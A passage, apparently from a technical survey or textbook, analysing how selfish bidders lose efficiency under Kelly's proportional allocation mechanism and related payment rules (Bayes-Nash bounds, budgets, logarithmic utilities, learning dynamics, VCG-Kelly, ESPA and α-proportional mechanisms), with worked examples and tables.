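At a Nash equilibrium, users can check that their bids are the best they can make from the price, their own rate and their own utility. Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that users therefore need less information than it might seem, but warn that nobody understands very well how users would reach the equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their bids.

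If users bid only once, they have to guess what others will do. In the usual model, each user's utility is an independent random draw from a distribution that everyone knows. Users see only their own utility and choose the bid that is best on average, given the others' strategies. When every user does this, their strategies form a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*.

On one link, Caragiannis and Voudouris proved that expected aggregate utility at a Bayes–Nash equilibrium is at least half of the expected optimum. The best earlier bound, by Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos, was 26.8%. The proof considers one particular bid that each user could have made. Suppose first that the others' bids add up to a known amount $B$, and that the user would get the share $x$ at the social optimum. By bidding $xB$, the user gets

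$$\frac{xB}{xB + B} = \frac{x}{1+x} \ge \frac{x}{2}$$

of the link, which is worth at least half of $U(x)$ because $U$ is concave and not negative. Caragiannis and Voudouris showed that the half survives if $B$ is random and the user bids $x$ times its average.

The equilibrium bid must do at least as well as this one. The shares $x$ sum to 1, so summing over users shows that total utility minus total payments is at least half of the optimum, less the expected total of the bids. Adding the payments back shows that total utility is at least half of the optimum.

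The proof uses little of the equilibrium's structure, so the true figure may well be higher. Caragiannis and Voudouris knew of no Bayes–Nash equilibrium on one link that loses more than 25%.

In a network the guarantee can disappear entirely. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*, considered a user whose route needs all $m$ links and whose utility equals its rate. A competitor wants only one link, chosen at random, and values it at $1/\sqrt{m}$ per unit. The first user does not know which link the competitor wants.

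With 100 links, the long-route user bids 1/1210 on each, and the competitor bids 1/121 on the one link they want. The long-route user gets all of the other 99 links but only 1/11 of the contested one, so their rate along the whole route is 1/11. Aggregate utility is 2/11, or 18% of the optimum, in which the long-route user gets everything. The long-route user doesn't know which link is contested, so to outbid the competitor they would have to bid high on all 100, although any positive bid would win the other 99. If they knew which link the competitor wanted, aggregate utility would be guaranteed to be at least 3/4 of the optimum.

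The problem arises when resources are useful only together. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that the guarantee of 1/2 holds for any number of resources if two bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A user who can send traffic over either of two parallel links meets this condition, but a long-route user does not, because each link is worthless without the others.

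### When users have limited budgets

So far we have assumed that users can pay whatever they think the capacity is worth. Suppose one user values a link of capacity 1 at 100 per unit but has only 0.01 to spend, while another has plenty of money and values the link at 1 per unit. The first bids 0.01 and the second bids 0.09, so the first gets a tenth of the link. Aggregate utility is 10.9 out of a possible 100, and it would be even lower if the first user had a smaller budget. We can conclude little about the Kelly mechanism from this example, because it would be hard to learn how much the poorer user values the link under any rule that relies on payments.

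Researchers therefore use a measure called *liquid welfare*, or effective welfare, which counts each user's utility only up to their budget $c_r$:

$$\sum_r \min\{U_r(d_r),\, c_r\}.$$

In the example, liquid welfare is 0.91 at equilibrium and at most 1.01, so by this measure the loss is about 10%.

Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017) proved in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* that the guarantee is exactly 1/2 for equilibria in which everyone makes a definite bid. One of their two-user examples comes close to this limit. The first user has utility $x$ and a budget of 0.083, and the second has utility $0.1x$ and no budget limit. At equilibrium the first user spends the whole budget and gets 91% of the link, for a liquid welfare of 0.092. Giving the first user only 8% of the link, which is worth as much as that user can pay, and the rest to the second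 would raise liquid welfare to 0.174. The ratio moves closer to 1/2 as the second user's slope gets smaller, with the first user's budget adjusted to match.

Changing the auction's rules cannot improve this guarantee by much. Caragiannis and Voudouris proved that no mechanism of this general kind can guarantee $n$ users more than $n/(2n-1)$ of the best liquid welfare, which is 2/3 for two users and close to 1/2 for many. Christodoulou and colleagues proved a guarantee of 38% for the Kelly mechanism when users on one link have limited budgets and do not know one another's utilities or budgets.

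## What happens in the game when utilities are logarithmic?

If user $r$ has the utility $w_r \log x_r$, the proportionally fair allocation is the social optimum. We cannot use the 3/4 guarantee to judge how close price-anticipating users come to it, because the logarithm is minus infinity at a rate of zero. Johari also assumes a finite slope at zero, which the logarithm lacks. Such assumptions are still common. For example, Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, assume that receiving nothing is worth zero to every user and measure the loss as a ratio.

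### Why the ratio of utilities fails

Suppose two users with weights 3 and 1 share a link that carries 1 gigabit per second. Proportional fairness gives them 0.75 and 0.25 gigabits per second. At the Nash equilibrium, calculated below, they get 0.634 and 0.366. Aggregate utility depends on the unit we use for the rates.

| Unit of rate | Capacity | Best aggregate utility | Aggregate utility at equilibrium | Equilibrium divided by best |
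|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabit | 1 | −2.25 | −2.37 | 1.05 |
| Half a gigabit | 2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Megabit | 1,000 | 25.38 | 25.26 | 0.995 |

The link and the users are the same in every row. Switching to a smaller unit adds the same constant to both totals, so their ratio can take almost any value. In gigabits the ratio exceeds 1, although the equilibrium is worse than the optimum.

We could make the theorem apply by changing the utility to $w_r \log(1 + 1000x_r)$, with rates in gigabits. This function is zero at a rate of zero, and at ordinary rates it differs from $w_r\log x_r$ by almost a constant. But the theorem's guarantee would be very weak, because the best total utility is 25.4 and the users would still have three quarters of that if the link lost four fifths of its capacity.

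### Measuring the loss

The difference between the two totals is 0.123 in every row of the table, because the constant cancels. Utility is in money here, so the difference is an amount of money. To judge whether it is large, we can convert it into capacity. Multiplying every rate by a factor $c$ adds $W\log c$ to aggregate utility, where $W$ is now the sum of the weights. A shortfall of $\Delta$ is therefore as bad as sharing a network fairly after every link's capacity has shrunk by the factor

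$$e^{-\Delta/W} = \prod_r \Big(\frac{x_r}{x^*_r}\Big)^{w_r/W},$$

where $x^*$ is the proportionally fair allocation. The right-hand side is the ratio of the weighted geometric means of the rates. In the example it is $e^{-0.123/4} = 0.97$, so the users lose as much as if the link had 3% less capacity. Caballero, Banchs and colleagues (2016), in *Network Slicing Games*, interpret a difference in logarithmic utilities in the same way, for a related game without payments.

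On a single full link of capacity 1, the fair share of user $r$ is $f_r = w_r/W$, and the shortfall becomes

$$\Delta = \sum_r w_r \log\frac{f_r}{x_r} = W \sum_r f_r \log\frac{f_r}{x_r}.$$

The last sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the fair shares and the actual ones, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who published it in 1951. Statisticians use it to measure how badly one set of probabilities $x$ describes outcomes that really follow another set $f$. Shares of a full link, like probabilities, cannot be negative and add up to 1, so the same formula works for both. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares agree and positive otherwise, since $\log u \le u - 1$ gives

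$$\sum_r f_r \log\frac{x_r}{f_r} \le \sum_r (x_r - f_r) = 0.$$

If two users with equal weights split a link 90 to 10, the geometric mean of their rates is 0.3 of the capacity, compared with 0.5 for an equal split. This lowers their total log utility as much as losing 40% of the capacity would under an equal split. As one user's share approaches zero, the divergence between the weights and the shares grows without limit.

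### The game on one link

Let $b_r$ be user $r$'s bid and $p$ the price per unit on a link of capacity 1. A price taker with weight $w$ buys $w/p$. A price-anticipating user buys until the slope of utility, times the fraction of the link that the user does not hold, equals the price:

$$\frac{w}{x}(1-x) = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{w}{p+w}.$$

Each user bids $px = w(1-x)$, which is less than their weight $w$, even though receiving no capacity would give them a utility of minus infinity.

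At an equilibrium every user bids, since a user with no capacity would gain from any small bid. The users' shares, $w_r/(p+w_r)$, must add up to 1. With $n$ users, their sum falls continuously from $n$ to 0 as the price $p$ rises from zero, so if $n$ is at least 2 it equals 1 at exactly one price, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

If all $n$ users have the same weight $w$, each gets $1/n$ of the link, which is the proportionally fair share. The price is $(n-1)w$, compared with $nw$ for price takers, so two users pay half of what price takers would pay, and a hundred users pay 99%. All the users reduce their payments by the same proportion, so their shares don't change and the only loss is the link owner's revenue.

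The modified utilities from the previous section show why equal weights are special. With logarithmic utilities they are $w_r(\log x_r - x_r)$, so the equilibrium maximises

$$\sum_r w_r \log x_r - \sum_r w_r x_r.$$

This is the proportional fairness objective minus a penalty for giving capacity to users with large weights. If every user has the same weight $w$, the penalty is $w$ however the link's full capacity is divided, so it does not affect the allocation.

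For weights of 3 and 1, the price solves $3/(p+3) + 1/(p+1) = 1$, which simplifies to $p^2 = 3$.

| | Price takers | Price-anticipating users |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 1.73 |
| Heavier user's share | 0.75 | 0.634 |
| Lighter user's share | 0.25 | 0.366 |
| Heavier user's payment | 3 | 1.10 |
| Lighter user's payment | 1 | 0.63 |

Both users are better off than they would be as price takers. The heavier user loses 0.50 of utility but pays 1.90 less, while the lighter user gains 0.38 of utility and pays 0.37 less. The owner's revenue falls by more than half.

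For any two users, the same algebra gives a price of $\sqrt{w_1w_2}$ and shares proportional to the square roots of the weights. Here the ratio of the shares is $\sqrt3$, not 3.

### The largest loss on one link

With two users, the loss is greatest when one weight is about 20 times the other, and it is then equivalent to losing 7.8% of the capacity. The loss is larger if many tiny users replace the lighter user. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and let one user have weight $f$ while the others are negligible individually. The tiny users behave as price takers, so the price solves

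$$\frac{f}{p+f} + \frac{1-f}{p} = 1.$$

The loss peaks at 9.6%, when the large user has 92% of the weight and gets only 75% of the link.

No other set of weights gives a larger divergence. At equilibrium $f_r/x_r = p+f_r$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(p+f_r)$ over the users, weighted by $f_r$. If $u_r = 1/(p+f_r)$, the divergence is the average of $-\log u_r$, and the average of $u_r$ is 1 because the shares $x_r$ add up to 1. Since $-\log u$ is convex, the divergence rises if we push all the values of $u_r$ to the ends of their range while keeping their mean at 1. Users as large as the largest, whose weight is $m$, then have some fraction $q$ of the total weight, and negligible users have the rest. Since the largest user already had weight $m$, $q$ is at least $m$. Differentiating shows that the divergence rises again if we increase $m$ to $q$ and let the price adjust. That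 leaves one user of weight $q$ among negligible ones, the case we have just solved.

The loss almost disappears when no user has a large share of the total weight. Because $\log u \le u-1$, the divergence is at most $\sum_r f_r(f_r/x_r - 1)$. At the equilibrium shares, this bound equals the variance of the weights $f_r$, with each user counted in proportion to $x_r$. If no weight exceeds $m$, the variance is at most $m^2/4$. The loss is therefore below 0.25% of the capacity if nobody has more than a tenth of the total weight.

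### Two links and three users

In a network, users bid separately on each link. If the others bid $B$ in total on a link of capacity $C$, a user must bid $Bx/(C-x)$ to get a rate of $x$ there. The slope of this bid is the marginal cost of rate on the link, and it equals $pC/(C-x)$, where $p$ is the link's price. A user stops buying when the sum of these marginal costs along the route equals the slope of utility.

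Take the two-link network with capacities of 1 and weights of 1, and let the long-route user's rate be $x$. Each short-route user has $1-x$ and faces a price of $p$, so the conditions are

$$\frac{1}{1-x} = \frac{p}{x} \ \text{ (short routes)}, \qquad \frac{1}{x} = \frac{2p}{1-x} \ \text{ (long route)}.$$

Eliminating $p$ gives $2x^2 = (1-x)^2$, and so $x = \sqrt2 - 1$.

| | Proportional fairness | Equilibrium |
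|---|---|---|
| Long-route user's rate | 0.333 | 0.414 |
| Each short-route user's rate | 0.667 | 0.586 |
| Price of each link | 1.5 | 0.707 |
| Total payments | 3 | 1.41 |
| Geometric mean of the rates | 0.529 | 0.522 |

The loss is about 1.4%. Equal weights no longer guarantee the fair allocation, because users with equal weights hold different fractions of the links. At the optimum, each short-route user would hold two thirds of a link and the long-route user only a third, so the short-route users have more reason to hold back.

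The long-route user's rate is the one that the $\alpha$-fair rule gives at $\alpha = 2$, and this is no accident. Suppose that exactly two users, $r$ and $s$, share a link $l$ with a positive price. The link is full, so $C_l - x_r = x_s$, and a little more rate costs user $r$ an extra $p_lC_l/x_s$ per unit. Adding these costs along the route, setting the sum equal to $w_r/x_r$ and dividing by $x_r$ gives

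$$\frac{w_r}{x_r^2} = \sum_{l \in r} \lambda_l, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{p_l C_l}{x_r x_s}.$$

Both users of the link have the same $\lambda_l$, so it can serve as the link's price in the problem of maximising $\sum_r (-w_r/x_r)$. The left-hand side of the equation is the slope of $-w_r/x_r$, so the equation is the optimality condition for that problem. If every link has exactly two users, the equilibrium is therefore the weighted $\alpha$-fair allocation with $\alpha = 2$, whatever the capacities.

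In a row of $L$ links with one short-route user on each, the long-route user gets $1/(1+\sqrt L)$ of the capacity at equilibrium, instead of the proportionally fair $1/(L+1)$. With ten links, the long-route user gets 0.24 instead of 0.09, and the loss is 7.2%. The loss peaks at 7.8% with 20 links and then declines. On a single link shared by two users with weights $L$ and 1, the lighter user gets the same shares as the long-route user, and the percentage loss is the same.

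The equilibrium no longer matches the $\alpha = 2$ allocation once a third user joins a link. With weights of 4, 1 and 1 on a single link, the user with weight 4 gets 0.54 of the capacity at equilibrium, 0.67 under proportional fairness and 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$.

For larger networks, a rough guarantee is available if all links have capacity 1 and each user has one route. Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that the equilibrium conditions are then those of a maximisation problem, as on one link, and that the equilibrium is unique. With logarithmic utilities, the problem is again to maximise $\sum_r w_r\log x_r - \sum_r w_rx_r$, now over all feasible allocations. Comparing the equilibrium $x$ with the optimum $x^*$ gives

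$$\Delta \le \sum_r w_r(x^*_r - x_r) < W,$$

because no rate exceeds 1. The weighted geometric mean is therefore always more than $1/e$, or 37%, of the best possible. This is probably far too pessimistic, since the examples here lose less than a tenth.

### Where logarithmic utilities come from

The calculations so far assume that users know what their competitors will bid. In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) asked whether users without this knowledge can learn to play the equilibrium by bidding repeatedly. They begin with a case where the logarithm comes from a practical setting.

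In *network slicing*, the owner of a mobile network divides its radio bandwidth among tenants, such as phone companies without masts of their own. In each round, tenants bid and receive bandwidth by the Kelly mechanism. Each tenant then serves its own customers one at a time, and a customer's data rate is proportional to the tenant's bandwidth. If tenant $j$ has $N_j$ customers and wants to treat them proportionally fairly, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of their rates. Every rate contains the tenant's bandwidth $B_j$ as a factor, so the sum is

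$$N_j \log B_j + \text{terms that do not depend on the bids}.$$

The tenant therefore has a logarithmic utility weighted by its number of customers. This makes the strong assumption that one unit of the sum of logarithms is worth one unit of money to every tenant. A tenant with richer customers might pay more per customer, which would give it a larger weight.

If one tenant has 30 customers and another has 10, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, so at equilibrium they get 0.634 and 0.366 of the bandwidth. The smaller tenant then has 73% more bandwidth per customer than the larger one, whereas proportional fairness would give every customer a fortieth of the total.

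### Learning to bid

Ben Mazziane and colleagues give each user a minimum bid and a budget, and let the owner hold back some capacity by adding a fixed amount $\delta$ to the sum of the bids before calculating the shares. They prove that the game still has exactly one equilibrium when utilities are logarithmic. The proof uses a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965, which normally requires a test on a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every user. In this game, it is enough to check that a single number is below 1. When users pay their bids, that number is at most $(\sum_r x_r^2)^2$, which is below 1 as long as no user has the whole link.

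The simplest way to learn is to play the *best response*, meaning the bid that would have been best against the others' bids in the previous round. If those bids, plus $\delta$, added up to $s$, a user with weight $w$ maximises $w\log\frac{b}{b+s} - b$. Setting the slope to zero gives $b^2 + sb = ws$, and so

$$b = \frac{-s + \sqrt{s^2 + 4ws}}{2},$$

or the nearest permitted bid if this one is outside the limits. Suppose the users with weights 3 and 1 start from the price takers' bids of 3 and 1, with $\delta = 0$. Their next bids are 1.30 and 0.79, and after four rounds they bid 1.11 and 0.64, very close to the equilibrium bids of 1.10 and 0.63.

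Simultaneous best responses can go wrong in other games, because everybody reacts to bids that the others are about to change. Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that they converge here if all $n$ users have the same minimum bid $\varepsilon$ and

$$\varepsilon > \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{(\sqrt n - 1)^2}{\sqrt n}\, w_{\max} - \delta\right),$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round. The minimum bid matters because a best response changes most sharply when the competing bids are small.

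This condition is demanding. With ten users and $\delta = 0$, the minimum bid must exceed 16% of the largest weight. A user with a tenth of that weight would never choose to bid so much, so the minimum changes the equilibrium the users are learning. The paper describes the required minimum as falling in proportion to $1/n$, but under its formula the minimum falls only as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, and with 100 users it is still 8% of the largest weight.

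The other learning rules change bids more cautiously. In *online gradient descent*, each user moves their bid a small step in the direction that would have raised their payoff in the last round. If everyone uses this rule, the bids converge to the equilibrium provided that the step sizes have an infinite sum, so that the bids can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the movement dies down. Step sizes proportional to $1/t$ in round $t$ meet both conditions, and the constant of proportionality can differ between users.

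In *dual averaging*, a user's bid depends on the sum of all past slopes of the payoff, so old rounds count as much as recent ones. Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that if each user keeps a suitable fixed step size under this rule, a measure of the average distance from equilibrium over $T$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. The constant grows as the minimum bid shrinks, because the logarithm is very steep near zero.

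Both cautious rules guarantee that a user's average payoff approaches that of the best single bid they could have repeated throughout, whatever the other users do. Best response does not guarantee this. The shortfall is called regret. Theorists usually limit regret with step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, which shrink slightly too slowly for the convergence theorem on gradient descent to apply.

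In simulations, all users had a weight of 100, a minimum bid of 1 and a budget of 400. The table gives the number of rounds until the bids were within $10^{-5}$ of the best responses to one another.

| Learning rule | 2 users | 10 users | 20 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient descent, shrinking steps | 37 | 19 | 20 |
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | 122 | 240 | 252 |
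| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 195 | 311 | 330 |
| Dual averaging, shrinking steps | More than 3,000 | More than 3,000 | More than 3,000 |

Best response was the fastest rule in every case, even though the theorem would have required a minimum bid above 10. The theorem's condition is therefore far from necessary. When the users had different weights, best response needed at most 15 rounds, while gradient descent with shrinking steps needed up to 1,811. In experiments with a family of mechanisms that includes Kelly's, Caragiannis and colleagues also found that bidders who used online learning settled at the unique equilibrium.

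### When users learn in different ways

All the convergence theorems assume that everyone follows the same rule. Ben Mazziane and colleagues also simulated ten users with equal weights who followed two different rules, and the bids did not appear to converge to the equilibrium. When nine users played best responses and one used gradient descent or dual averaging, that one user's bid kept oscillating and their payoff repeatedly fell well below the equilibrium level, while the other nine bids hardly moved. Bids also oscillated in mixtures of gradient descent and dual averaging when either rule had only one user, but settled when each had at least two.

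Some mixtures of best response with another rule seemed to reach a steady state away from the equilibrium. Their bids were probably still drifting slowly when the simulation ended, because under all three rules a bid stops moving for good only if it is a best response, and the game has only one set of bids that are all best responses to one another.

The effect on average payoffs was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the equilibrium payoff was about 0.655, every group's average was between 0.64 and 0.67. Users who played best responses earned slightly more than the equilibrium payoff, and those who followed another rule earned slightly less when they were fewer than 30% of the users.

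## Can payment rules make selfish users reach the optimum?

In the Kelly mechanism, large users bid less to keep the price down, which can reduce aggregate utility by up to a quarter from its maximum. Some sharing games don't involve money, but an operator that can charge users might choose payments that remove this incentive.

### Charging users for the loss they cause

The textbook answer is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which combines ideas that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published between 1961 and 1973. Each user $r$ reports a whole utility function $\tilde U_r$, which may be false. The operator chooses the feasible allocation $x^*$ that maximises the sum of the reported utilities, and charges user $r$

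$$m_r = \max_{x:\,x_r=0}\sum_{s\ne r}\tilde U_s(x_s) - \sum_{s\ne r}\tilde U_s(x^*_s).$$

This is the best total the other users could have had without user $r$, minus the total they actually get. User $r$'s payoff is therefore

$$U_r(x^*_r) + \sum_{s\ne r}\tilde U_s(x^*_s) - \text{a term that } r\text{'s report cannot change}.$$

If user $r$ reports the truth, the operator maximises exactly the first two terms, so no other report can give user $r$ a better result, whatever the others report. When everyone is truthful, the allocation is the social optimum.

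For the earlier pair of users, with utilities $4\sqrt x$ and $2\sqrt x$ on a link of capacity 1, VCG gives the optimal allocation of 0.8 and 0.2. Without the first user, the second would have the whole link and a utility of 2 instead of 0.89, so the first user pays 1.11. By the same calculation, the second pays 0.42.

Reporting a utility function is difficult because the function assigns a value to every possible rate, so in general no finite list of numbers describes it.

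VCG also has bad equilibria. Suppose one user values the whole link at 1 and another values it at 0.01, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If the second user reports a value of 2 and the first reports zero, the second gets the link and pays nothing. The first could win it only by paying 2. Neither gains by changing their report, yet aggregate utility is 1% of the maximum. We can perhaps dismiss this outcome in VCG because the first user would have done at least as well by reporting truthfully, but we can't use that argument for mechanisms with simpler bids.

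### One number in place of a function

Kelly's network treats a payment $w$ as if the user's utility were $w\log x$. Two groups independently realised that an operator could use this proxy utility inside VCG. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, studied networks with one bid per route. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, allowed any convex set of feasible allocations.

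A user's bid $\theta$ now stands for the utility $\theta f(x)$, where $f$ is a fixed, strictly concave function such as the logarithm. The operator maximises the sum of these proxy utilities and charges VCG payments calculated from them, instead of charging each user its bid.

As in Kelly's scheme, a proxy only has to match the slope of the user's real utility at the social optimum $x^*$. If each user chooses $\theta_r$ so that $\theta_r f'(x^*_r) = U_r'(x^*_r)$, then $x^*$ maximises the sum of the proxies. It also maximises user $r$'s objective, which is their real utility plus the others' proxies. These bids are therefore an efficient Nash equilibrium.

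For the two square-root users and logarithmic proxies, these bids are 1.79 and 0.45, the same as the price takers' bids in Kelly's scheme. They pay less, however. If user $r$ left, everyone else's share would grow by the factor $1/(1-x_r)$, so the payment is

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{s\ne r}\theta_s\Big)\log\frac{1}{1-x_r},$$

or 0.72 for the first user and 0.40 for the second.

Users no longer have a bid that is best whatever the others do, because the right $\theta_r$ depends on the rate they end up with. Bluffs like the one above are also harder to dismiss. Johari and Tsitsiklis describe identical users, one of whom bids so high that the others give up, even though the optimum divides the link equally. On a single link, such equilibria disappear if at least two users have utilities that are infinitely steep at zero, because these users want some capacity at any price and a high bid cannot drive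 them out.

### One bid for a whole route

The Kelly mechanism guarantees 3/4 of the best total value in networks only if users bid separately on every link. Yang and Hajek showed that the total can fall far lower when each user makes one bid for a whole route. Suppose 100 links of capacity 1 form a line. Each link has a short-route user who values a unit at 1, and one long-route user, who crosses every link, values a unit at 10. The total value is highest, at 100, when the long-route user gets nothing. At equilibrium that user gets 10/11 of every link, and the total is about 18.

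The short-route users have a free-rider problem. When one of them bids more, the long-route user's share falls on all 100 links, but the bidder benefits on only one. Together the short-route users bid 0.08, while the long-route user bids 0.83. Adding more links to the row can bring the loss as close to 100% as we like.

VCG payments avoid this problem with a single bid per route. Yang and Hajek proved that every equilibrium is efficient if each link has at least two users who need only that link and whose utilities are infinitely steep at zero. Johari and Tsitsiklis's condition requires less competition. Roughly, whenever one user's rate changes a little, the other active users must be able to adjust theirs so that every full link stays full.

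The two-link network meets this condition if everyone has the utility $\sqrt x$. At equilibrium the long-route user gets the optimal 0.2 and each short-route user gets 0.8. With logarithmic proxies, the long-route user pays 0.20. Each short-route user pays only 0.03, because removing one would hardly help the long-route user, who would still face competition on the other link.

Users can also request rates instead of offering money. In Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, users pick a rate for each route and pay the links' marginal costs. If marginal costs rise linearly with traffic, the users lose at most a third of the maximum aggregate surplus.

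### Proportional shares with a different payment

Maheswaran and Basar (2006), in *Efficient signal proportional allocation (ESPA) mechanisms*, kept Kelly's proportional shares and changed only the payments. Let $B$ be the sum of all bids on a link of capacity 1, and $B_{-r}$ the sum without user $r$. The payment is

$$m_r = B_{-r}\int_0^{\theta_r}\frac{g(t+B_{-r})}{(t+B_{-r})^2}\,dt,$$

where $g$ is an increasing function that the operator chooses.

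When user $r$ raises their bid slightly, their share grows by $B_{-r}/B^2$ per unit of extra bid. The rule charges $g(B)$ per unit for that extra share without changing the charge for the rest of the share. Every user therefore buys until $U_r'(x_r) = g(B)$. Since $g(B)$ is the same for everyone, all users' marginal utilities are equal, which is the condition for the social optimum. In the Kelly mechanism, by contrast, larger users face a higher marginal cost.

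With $g(B)=B$, the integral gives $m_r = B_{-r}\log(B/B_{-r})$, which is the VCG–Kelly payment with logarithmic proxies. Johari and Tsitsiklis showed that every mechanism in Maheswaran and Basar's family is a special case of their own. With $g(B)=B^2$, the payment is $\theta_r B_{-r}$, the user's own bid times the sum of the others' bids. The two square-root users then pay 0.36 each, although one gets four times as much capacity as the other.

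That example is extreme, but Yang and Hajek (2006), in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*, proved that larger users always pay less per unit when the marginal price depends only on the sum of the bids. They also found that the operator can vary its revenue widely. If $g(B)=B^k$, the allocation is the same for every $k$, but unit prices approach the price takers' price as $k$ shrinks towards zero, and approach zero as $k$ grows.

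Bluffs are possible here too. If one user bids so much that $g(B)$ exceeds what anyone else would pay for a first unit, the others bid nothing, and the formula charges the bluffer zero. Caragiannis and colleagues list ESPA as fully efficient even at its worst equilibrium, but this requires some protection against bluffs. Maheswaran and Basar add a tiny fixed bid on the operator's behalf, and the equilibrium approaches the optimum as that bid shrinks. Yang and Hajek found that bids also settle at an efficient equilibrium if all users start with positive bids and each gradually raises or lowers their bid according to whether another unit is worth more than $g(B)$. Each user can work out $B$ from their own bid and share.

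### Must the price differ between users?

Charging users different unit prices can look unfair, and regulators may object. An operator might therefore want to collect a single number from each user and charge everyone the same unit price.

Johari and Tsitsiklis studied mechanisms in which each bid selects a demand curve from a fixed family and the operator sets the price at which total demand equals capacity. They required that users can express any demand at any price, and that each user's payoff is a concave function of the bid. Every mechanism that meets these conditions divides the link in proportion to bids. None guarantees more than 3/4 of the optimum, and only the Kelly mechanism, up to a rescaling of the bids, guarantees that much.

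Even if users submit entire demand curves, when the operator charges one price almost any division can be an equilibrium, including very inefficient ones. But Yang and Hajek describe a scheme in which two users also name a price, everyone pays the higher of the two, and every equilibrium is efficient. Neither of the two can lower the price alone, and the amounts users want add up to the capacity only at the price that would arise if all users were price takers. The scheme depends on those two users trying to balance supply and demand, which is a strange role to give selfish bidders.

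*Optimal Allocation of a Divisible Good to Strategic Buyers*, by Sanghavi and Hajek, keeps Kelly's rule that users pay their bids but changes how the good is shared, so users no longer face a single price. With two users, the lower bidder gets half the ratio of the lower bid to the higher, and the higher bidder gets the rest. Bids of 1 and 3 give shares of 1/6 and 5/6, where Kelly's rule would give 1/4 and 3/4. Favouring the higher bidder offsets that user's tendency to hold back. The mechanism guarantees two users 7/8 of the optimum, and no other mechanism in which they pay their bids does better.

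A worst case for two users occurs when they value a unit at 2 and 1. They bid 1/2 and 1/4, the first gets three quarters of the link, and aggregate utility is 1.75 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.67 under the Kelly mechanism. Sanghavi and Hajek's numerical experiments suggest that the guarantee is only slightly lower for more users. The ranking reverses when users have limited budgets. Caragiannis and Voudouris proved that this mechanism then guarantees only a third of the best liquid welfare, while Kelly's guarantees half.

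### The α-proportional mechanism

Caragiannis and colleagues found a way past 3/4 with a one-number bid and a single price. The bid $\theta_r$ stands for the proxy utility

$$\theta_r\,\frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1,$$

with $\theta_r\log x$ at $\alpha=1$. The operator maximises the sum of the proxies and charges everyone the link's shadow price $p$. At the maximum every proxy has slope $\theta_r x_r^{-\alpha}=p$, so

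$$x_r = \frac{\theta_r^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_s\theta_s^{1/\alpha}}, \qquad p = \Big(\sum_s\theta_s^{1/\alpha}\Big)^{\alpha},$$

and user $r$ pays $p\,x_r$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the Kelly mechanism. At $\alpha=1/4$ shares are proportional to the fourth powers of the bids, so bids of 2 and 1 divide the link 16 to 1, at a price of 2.03.

The proxy has the same formula as the α-fair family, but here $\alpha$ is a parameter of the rule to which users adjust their bids. It doesn't describe what users want or how much a planner favours small rates. Whatever their real utilities, price takers would reach the social optimum for those utilities at every $\alpha$.

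To see what price-anticipating users do, hold the other bids fixed. If user $r$ takes a share $x$, the others must fit into $1-x$, which happens at the price

$$p(x) = \Big(\frac{T}{1-x}\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad T=\sum_{s\ne r}\theta_s^{1/\alpha}.$$

The user pays $x\,p(x)$, and stops buying where the slope of this payment equals the slope of utility:

$$U_r'(x) = p\Big(1+\alpha\,\frac{x}{1-x}\Big).$$

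The second term in the brackets is the user's incentive to hold back, and $\alpha$ scales it down. When $\alpha$ is small, a slightly higher bid gets the user much more capacity, so the user can buy more without raising the price much.

This also shows how the mechanism avoids Johari and Tsitsiklis's limit. When $\alpha<1$, a user's payoff need not be concave in the bid, so the mechanism is outside their class. But the payoff is concave in the share, because $x\,p(x)$ is convex in the share, so the equation above still identifies the user's best choice. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that it is unique if utilities are increasing and differentiable.

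### The guarantee

The worst case has the same form as for the Kelly mechanism, with one large user whose utility is $x$ and many tiny users who value capacity at almost exactly the price. If the large user's share is $d$, the equilibrium condition gives $p = (1-d)/(1-(1-\alpha)d)$, and aggregate utility is

$$d + \frac{(1-d)^2}{1-(1-\alpha)d},$$

against a best value of 1. This is smallest at $d = 1/(1+\sqrt\alpha)$, where it equals

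$$\frac{1+2\sqrt\alpha}{(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2}.$$

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is worse, for any concave utilities that are zero at a rate of zero. The largest possible loss is therefore $\alpha/(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$, which is 1/4 at $\alpha=1$, 1/9 at $\alpha=1/4$ and 0.8% at $\alpha=0.01$. Johari and Tsitsiklis had studied the same family for $\alpha\ge1$, where their formula for the guarantee simplifies to the same expression and the guarantee weakens as $\alpha$ grows.

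The guarantee does not cover logarithmic utilities, but users with those utilities also benefit from the weaker incentive to hold back. With weights of 3 and 1, the heavier user's proportionally fair share is 0.75. At equilibrium that user gets 0.634 when $\alpha=1$ and 0.684 when $\alpha=1/4$.

### Why α cannot be zero

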